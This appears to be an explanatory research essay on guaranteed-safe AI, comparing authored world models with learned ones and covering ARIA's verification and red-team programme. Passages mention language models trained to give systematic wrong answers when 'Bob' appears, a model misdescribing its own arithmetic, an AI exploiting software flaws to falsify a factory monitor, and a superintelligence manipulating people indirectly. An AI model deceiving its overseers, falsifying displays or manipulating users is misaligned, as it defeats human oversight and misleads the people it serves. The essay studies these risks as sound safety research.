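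Ammann writes that any theorem in the database would be "guaranteed true", apart from errors in the proof checker or its axioms. This is a small exception in pure mathematics, but the axioms of a world model include everything the engineers have assumed about the pipes, the pumps and the town.

The software company HASH leads the work on how people and AI systems interact. On its blog, HASH describes Brunch, a tool for writing and auditing formal models, and Petrinaut, an editor for Petri nets. It also set up SemType, a public registry of data types that people and AI agents are meant to share. If "free chlorine" and "total chlorine" were separate types, software could warn anyone who tried to join them. This extends unit checking to differences that units don't capture, but somebody still has to choose the right type for each variable.

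One change to the plan makes it harder to reconcile with human auditing. Dalrymple required a modelling language that people could understand, but Ammann expects AI agents to be its heaviest users and wants the database built around how they work. People would see the models through an interface, perhaps as diagrams, so they would also have to trust the software that draws the models. If that software hid the join behind a single box labelled "chlorine", people could approve the diagram without seeing the assumption.

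Dalrymple admits in a footnote that even a fully transparent model, such as a model of crime, can encode bias in its parameters and structure "in hard-to-notice ways". The programme therefore also funds social scientists to study how affected people could help set specifications and acceptable risks. That may help with questions such as how much lead is tolerable, but only if someone has already identified lead as a risk.

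### What the teams have produced

The theory strand is the oldest part of the programme. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Together they are supposed to define the modelling languages in a document about as long as a dissertation, but no finished version seems to have appeared yet.

CatColab gives some idea of how far the practical work has come. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) announced new analyses for Petri nets and notebooks that users can build out of other notebooks. In July, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) presented a way to connect CatColab to Decapodes, a separate program for differential equations in physics. So CatColab already handles several modelling languages, but adding another kind still takes research.

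Most of the evidence from users concerns what they want. According to ARIA, a team led by HASH's chief executive and chief technology officer interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes. HASH says that it is testing the tools with companies, but has not included any results in its post. The interviews are a sensible way to learn what a model should contain, but they don't show whether a supply-chain manager can find a mistake in one.

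The closest thing to a user test was a workshop on models of global health in January 2026. According to the American Institute of Mathematics' *Formal scientific modeling*, the participants included mathematicians, epidemiologists, public health workers and philosophers. They considered whether specialists misunderstand one another's models because the models' formal structures are incompatible, not just their vocabularies. Tim Hosgood of the Topos Institute, one of the organisers, concluded in *Why build a categorical model?* (2026) that building a model in this way is "useful and also complex", and much easier with the right tools. His conclusion is an informed opinion, as the workshop had no control group.

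Hosgood's *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1* (Topos Institute, 2026) describes a small result that grew out of a conversation at the workshop and is now part of CatColab. In it he asks what people mean when they claim that such modelling makes assumptions explicit. Mass action is a good test of the claim. It assumes that molecules meet at random, as in a well-stirred tank, which fails for a chemical in the film on a pipe wall because it meets far fewer of the others. Anyone who selects "mass action" from a menu has stated this assumption explicitly, and an expert can find it at once, but a user who doesn't know what mass action requires won't learn it from the menu.

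A proper test would give auditors models with deliberate mistakes, such as the faulty join, and compare how many they find with and without the tools. No funded team seems to have published such a test. It would be much more useful than another feature, because reviewers tend to accept bad formal specifications.

### Why ARIA chose software first

ARIA had practical reasons for starting with cybersecurity. AI systems have become much better at finding ways into software, and Dalrymple pointed out that people get results faster in information technology than in physical industries. In its call for proposals, ARIA also says that the ways to attack a computer purely by sending it data are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". ARIA leaves out attacks that rely on tricked employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. It estimates that purely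 digital attacks account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

The choice also makes grounding much easier. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter by Ammann, gives the example of zlib, a program that nearly every computer uses to compress files. Researchers used AI to rewrite it in the formal language Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x. A file is a sequence of bytes, and a verifier can reason about bytes directly. Nobody needs a probe or a chemist to find out what x refers to. The specification can still be too weak, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

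It is less clear what a model's terms refer to where software meets hardware. ARIA notes that processors' behaviour is typically described only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and that the ambiguities are discovered when two implementations disagree. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, raises a more ordinary problem. The proof might show that no unauthorised message passes from port 1 to port 2. If a technician plugs the internet cable into port 2, the proof remains valid but the pumps are exposed, much as they would be if a chlorine sensor were in the wrong place. ARIA's call excludes such mistakes, which it counts as misconfiguration.

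AI has greatly reduced the human work needed for the proofs themselves. The proof for seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per working day. On a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, and for 44% and 27% in two others. But the benchmark supplied the specifications. Galois, another software company, is developing an ARIA-funded benchmark called Metron, which it describes as a measure of how well AI systems reason formally about code. Metron is also mainly about proofs, so progress on either benchmark would give us little evidence about whether people can write and audit the right specification.

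ARIA plans to test specifications by attacking the finished software. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Under the funding call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying something, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and the final week is for reviewing the results. According to the call, a specification may be incomplete and its assumptions may fail in use. The planned start date was September 1, 2026, with the first attacks due in mid-October.

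A red team is a good check because it doesn't have to accept the model's variables. If the attackers get in, the proof didn't cover something, whatever its writers meant by their terms. This test would be difficult to repeat for a waterworks, because nobody is allowed to expose a town to lead to find out whether the model omits it. Success with software would show that AI can reduce the work needed to produce proofs and that attackers can expose bad specifications, but it would be weak evidence that people can ground a variable like "harmed".

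In the original plan, Dalrymple's criteria for early applications also ruled out problems whose main difficulty was a lack of scientific consensus or of sufficiently detailed measurements. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they exclude most of the cases where grounding is difficult.

### From correctness to consistency

Ammann hopes to return to physical systems later and lists water treatment among the possible applications. She treats scientific modelling, for example of epidemics, ecosystems or the economy, as a separate frontier. The goal there would be to make complex models easier to audit and combine, without certifying an AI system to act on them. She writes that this may mean "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain.

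She doesn't define the phrase. It most naturally means that a verifier would check whether models, data and assumptions contradict one another, instead of trying to prove that a system meets its specification. Smith would have said that a proof of correctness never established more than this, since it only compares one formal description with another. For an ecosystem, though, the change is a concession, because scientists may have several rival models and no agreed one for a proof to rely on.

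Checking for contradictions can still expose differences in meaning. Suppose one model of a bay implies that seals eat 1,000 tonnes of fish a year, while another implies that the bay produces only 800 tonnes a year and the stock is stable. The verifier reports a contradiction. The ecologists investigate and find that "fish" means every species in the first model but only cod in the second, so both models could be right. If the first model had implied that seals eat 600 tonnes, the two models would have passed the check, and the ecologists would have had no reason to compare their definitions.

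## Whether grounding an authored model is easier than decoding a learned one

The ecologists can find out what "fish" means in each model by reading its definitions or asking its authors. If both models were neural networks trained on catch records, the concept might be spread over thousands of internal values, and there would be nobody to ask. So an explicit model may make the ontology identification problem easier, even if it doesn't remove it.

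Suppose the waterworks can choose between two world models. The authored model has separate variables for free chlorine and monochloramine. The other is a neural network trained on the records of many waterworks to predict future measurements from past measurements and the doses. The specification limits free chlorine, so whichever model the engineers use, they need something in it that represents free chlorine.

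### The two tasks compared

| | Grounding an authored model | Decoding a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the variables | People, or AI systems whose choices people approved | Nobody; they emerged in training |
| Correcting a single error | Change one equation, definition or sensor | Usually retrain, which may change other things too |
| When meaning can change unnoticed | When the equipment, the world or the text of the model changes | When the equipment or the world changes, and at every retraining |
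| Coverage | What the authors thought of | Whatever left a trace in the training data |
| Predictive accuracy | Often lower in complicated domains | Often higher, at least in familiar conditions |
| Main costs | Writing and reviewing the model, measuring | Finding the concepts, measuring |

Decoding a learned model still requires testing water from the taps. To find where the network represents free chlorine, the engineers would probably train a probe, a simple formula that reads the network's internal values, on samples in which a chemist had measured free chlorine. If the chemist's test counts chloramine as free chlorine, the probe will learn to find the wrong quantity. For anything people can measure, decoding therefore includes most of the work of grounding, plus a search through the network's internal values.

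Errors are also easier to correct in the authored model. If the sensor counts 15% of the monochloramine as free chlorine instead of 10%, an engineer changes one number and runs the verifier again. The engineers could retrain the network on corrected records, but they would then have to test the probe again, because retraining may have changed the values it reads.

The authored model can be worse in one respect, because its variable names can mislead people. When ammonia changes what a sensor responds to, people may still trust a variable called "free_chlorine" because of its name, a risk that doesn't arise with a label like "neuron 548" in a learned model.

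The learned model's main advantage is coverage. If its training data include lead tests from cities that changed their disinfectant, it may predict that lead levels will rise in Washington. The authored model can't, because it has no variable for lead. But the engineers would benefit from the learned model's prediction only if they looked at the predicted lead tests.

Decoding can even take less work. If the specification mentions five quantities, the engineers have to find only those five in the network, and good labels might make that quick. With the authored model, they would have to write and review all 300 variables. The extra work gives them a different kind of assurance. An engineer can trace the value of C from the probe in the pipe through each equation and see which step would fail if the water changed. The evidence for a probe of the network is mostly its agreement with the chemist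 on past samples, and an AI system that searches for unusual policies may make the water very different from those samples.

### What researchers can read from trained networks

Many supporters of guaranteed-safe AI chose it partly because they had little hope for decoding. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post welcoming the first ARIA thesis, describes ambitious attempts to interpret language models as very unlikely to succeed. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad considers verification easier than such interpretation, because interpretation requires people to understand a network's mechanisms. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022.

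davidad also argues that the safety of a trained system depends on its behaviour. If two networks always give the same outputs for the same inputs, one cannot be safe and the other unsafe, whatever their internal values represent (unless somebody tampers with those values directly). This is a good reason not to decode the AI system that acts. It doesn't carry over to a learned world model, where the quantity that the specification needs may not be among the outputs.

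The most direct experiments on eliciting latent knowledge are more encouraging than the worst-case arguments. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still usually recover the right answer from the models' internal activations. On a measure of how well true and false statements can be told apart, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between the honest and dishonest conditions, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it was trained on. That drop matters because ARC's reporter also has to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. The researchers had also planted the errors themselves, so they knew there was something to find.

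In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. When it named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. Replacing this with the corresponding values for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so researchers can sometimes correct a single concept in a network too. But their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that when asked how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, although it had calculated the sum in another way.

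Labelled examples have been hard to replace. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal values into many separate features, which people then try to name. A Google DeepMind team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that these features were worse than ordinary probes trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially for unfamiliar kinds of prompt. To the extent that decoding relies on labels, it relies on people having already grounded the concept.

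In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. Such representations could make decoding much easier, but they would help least with the mismatches that worried Christiano and colleagues, where the machine's variables match no human concept. The easiest way to decode a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but changes in training could make that reasoning less informative. The variables in an authored model keep the same meaning whichever AI system people use with it.

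### What a general decoder would have to know

ARC's vault example requires a decoder that learns from cases people can judge and remains reliable in cases they cannot. One reply to ARC is that any method guaranteed to do this would have to accomplish a surprising amount.

The argument starts from a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and a set C of cases in which it has an objective answer. People can judge a smaller set E₀ perfectly. An automated ontology identifier receives labelled cases from the easy set, along with a predictor whose calculations contain the answer in a form that some simple function can read. It returns a reporter with two properties. The reporter is conservative, which means that it never answers yes when the truth is no. It is also helpful, in that it correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Such an identifier can expand its own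 training data:

1. Apply it to E₀ and collect the new cases in which the reporter answers yes. All these answers are correct.
2. Add these cases to E₀ to form a larger easy set, E₁.
3. Train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and apply the identifier to E₁.
4. Repeat until no new cases appear.

If a suitable predictor exists for every easy set the process reaches, the process can stop only when the easy set includes all of C. It would then have produced an oracle for every case from a few simple labelled ones.

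This is suspicious because extending a concept often depends on what people value. Suppose robotic surgery turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but its body cannot use any food on Earth, so it starves. Moving or rotating the dog would have done no harm, and a mirrored diamond is as good as the original. To extend "healthy" correctly to the mirrored dog, a decoder would need information about what people want from a dog, which labels for simple factual questions don't contain. A decoder could instead abstain in such cases, but it would need much the same information to recognise them.

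Critics point out that C was supposed to contain only cases with an objective answer, so if it is unclear whether the mirrored dog counts as healthy, the case was never in C. If C does include such cases, they argue, the surprising conclusion comes from assuming that a suitable predictor exists for every easy set, which was already implausible. They add that a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could then keep to situations in which the diamond is clearly safe.

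There is also no proof that the process ever reaches its resting point. If the first easy set covers half of all cases and later rounds add 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, coverage never exceeds 60%, even though every round increases it. Real decoders also make mistakes. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of completing 20 rounds without an error would be only about 82%, and later reporters would learn from any errors.

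The argument makes it doubtful that a small set of simple labels could replace human decisions about new cases. It doesn't show that a general decoder is impossible, and its proponents don't claim that it does. They also accept that people might come to understand a particular network piece by piece.

An authored model has an advantage here. When the waterworks engineers replaced C with two variables, somebody had to decide openly which one the old limit applied to. A decoder trained on old samples might have settled this without anyone noticing. The advantage disappears if the specification defines "harmed" with a neural network, because the network will extend the concept to new cases without anyone deciding how.

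### Hybrid models

Some proposals try to combine the accuracy of learning with the readability of an authored model. One is to train a network and then distil it by having an AI system write a readable program that reproduces the network's predictions. davidad proposes a stricter version for his architecture, in which AI modules help people build the world model and the developers then discard the modules. They train a new system to act, and it learns about the world only from simulations in the human-understood model. Nobody has to decode the discarded modules, provided that people really understand the model those modules helped build.

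Distillation usually loses some accuracy. Suppose the network predicts free chlorine to within 0.05 mg/L and the readable program only to within 0.15. The engineers could accept the wider margin and keep the predicted value between 0.35 and 3.85 mg/L. Or they could keep part of the network as a correction r:

C = D·exp(−kT) + r.

Knowing what C means doesn't require decoding r, because a chemist can compare the corrected prediction with the water at the tap. Decoding becomes necessary when r reflects something the specification should mention, as the unexplained variable G8 reflected lead in Washington's pipes.

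Another hybrid is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an alternative to AI systems that act on their own. It is meant to explain the world, not to act in it or please people. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by reasoning from those theories. Both parts represent uncertainty explicitly to avoid overconfident predictions.

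To see how this could work, suppose two theories remain plausible after the system has studied the waterworks. Theory A has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance that a new treatment will leave some tap with too little chlorine. Theory B has a probability of 10% and implies a 30% chance. The combined probability is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309,

or about 3%. A credal set containing both theories would give the worst case, 30%. Either way, a mistake in one theory does less damage than it would if the engineers had only that theory.

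But the calculation makes sense only if "too little chlorine" means the same thing in both theories. Theory A might have a single variable for chlorine, while theory B distinguishes free from combined chlorine. Someone or something has to translate the question into each theory's terms, just as de Blanc's map φ translated between an agent's old and new models. A chemist could do this in an afternoon for two readable theories, but the question-answering part would have to do it for thousands. If that part is a neural network, people again have to decode a learned model, this time to find out how it interprets the question.

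A readable theory also still needs to be grounded, since it can explain every recorded reading even if the sensor measured the wrong substance.

### The robot factory

All these hybrids still need a good enough explicit model. A reviewer commenting on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of davidad's plan doubts that anyone could build one for useful work. The reviewer thinks that safely running a factory that makes robots is about the least AI would have to do to be useful, and finds it "quite implausible" that davidad's approach could prove this safe.

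The reviewer doubts that the simulation could be accurate enough with a feasible amount of computing, that a verifier could prove the relevant properties, and that governments and companies would pay for it. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They also cite *Microsoft Flight Simulator* and *The Sims* as evidence that people can build detailed worlds, but these games are weak evidence. *The Sims* only has to be entertaining, and its characters follow rules that its designers wrote.

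Undiscovered software flaws are a further problem. Suppose a manager wants a guarantee that a screen shows which programs are running in the factory. An AI system could exploit one of these flaws to falsify the display. Developers can't list flaws in the world model that nobody has found, so they would have to verify all the relevant hardware and software, or have the verifier reject any action that might exploit a flaw. Rejecting such actions takes much less work, but it may leave the AI system able to do very little.

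Grounding isn't the main difficulty inside the factory, because engineers can measure positions, forces and temperatures, and a rule that no robot arm moves while a person is within two metres is easy to state. A fairly small model may be enough if the specification covers only accidents in the building. But the robots leave the factory, and if the specification also requires that no robot ever injure a customer, the model has to cover customers' homes.

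The proponents answer that useful tasks can be much narrower. davidad's example is robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only by following a highly structured script. *Safety First*, a post about the hypothesis behind this answer, explains that safety requires only the absence of harmful outcomes, which its author hopes is easier than making an AI system share all our values. davidad thinks his approach would most likely fail by producing an AI system that does nothing. This risk is reasonable because such a failure would be visible and fairly harmless.

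The solar-panel task shows how conservative specifications can make grounding easier. The engineers don't need a perfect definition of "animal" if the robot avoids every roof on which its thermal camera detects something warm. This rule will reject some roofs because of a warm chimney, which costs money but does no harm. It can also miss an animal, because a hibernating bat may be as cold as the roof. A biologist who read the rule would probably spot this problem, and the engineers could add an inspection for bats without changing the rest of the model.

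A reviewer of the project, who had co-written the explanation, called the complete lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. The reviewer would have liked small prototypes early on, to test whether the approach works at all, and expected them to fail. The original roadmap had included a toy version of *Super Mario* with credal sets, but two years later nobody had published one. A commenter who had studied the underlying mathematics for half a year couldn't work out what such a version would be. ARIA did later invite proposals for testing its approach in a video game. A game would be a good test of modelling and proof but a poor test of grounding, because its designers choose all the variables.

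The later review also suggests a fallback: developers could give up formal verification and write AI systems as ordinary, readable software. This would keep the advantages of named variables and single corrections, but without the guarantee.

### Closed and open domains

An electricity grid is a relatively closed domain. Engineers designed most of its parts, standard instruments measure the quantities that matter, and operators can disconnect a section to test it. Grounding an authored model of a grid should therefore usually be easier than decoding a learned one. Where the learned model predicts better, it can be used to correct the authored model's prediction of a measured quantity. ARIA's early preference for such domains therefore made sense.

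In an open social domain, such as a chatbot's conversations with millions of people, both tasks are hard. No instrument measures whether advice has manipulated someone. A network trained on human writing may well have a richer concept of manipulation than anyone could put into a formula, but people could check a probe for it only against their own judgement, which a skilled manipulator would have influenced. People can at least argue about what an authored definition leaves out. davidad thinks the approach needs abstractions, defined in terms of the formal model, that reliably pick out at least the worst outcomes. People still have to discover these abstractions, and a natural latent for "manipulated", if it exists, would be a candidate.

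His own proposal for very capable chatbots is to avoid the problem. Until researchers can fully align AI with human values, he would allow the most capable systems to influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. Joe Collman, a frequent critic in the comments, replies that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, which falls short of what Collman expects from something called "guaranteed safe". Wei Dai raises a similar difficulty. Any useful AI system will have countless small effects on what people later think and do, so the specification has to permit these effects while forbidding propaganda, and Dai doesn't see how a specification could separate the two.

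Collman also questions whether excluding catastrophes is enough. A system might keep the risk of what its specification defines as a catastrophe below one per thousand years and still produce a world that hardly anyone would want. He expects that a system free to help in ways nobody had considered would also be free to do harm in such ways. Solar-panel robots can do without that freedom, but people use a chatbot largely because they can't list in advance what they will ask it.
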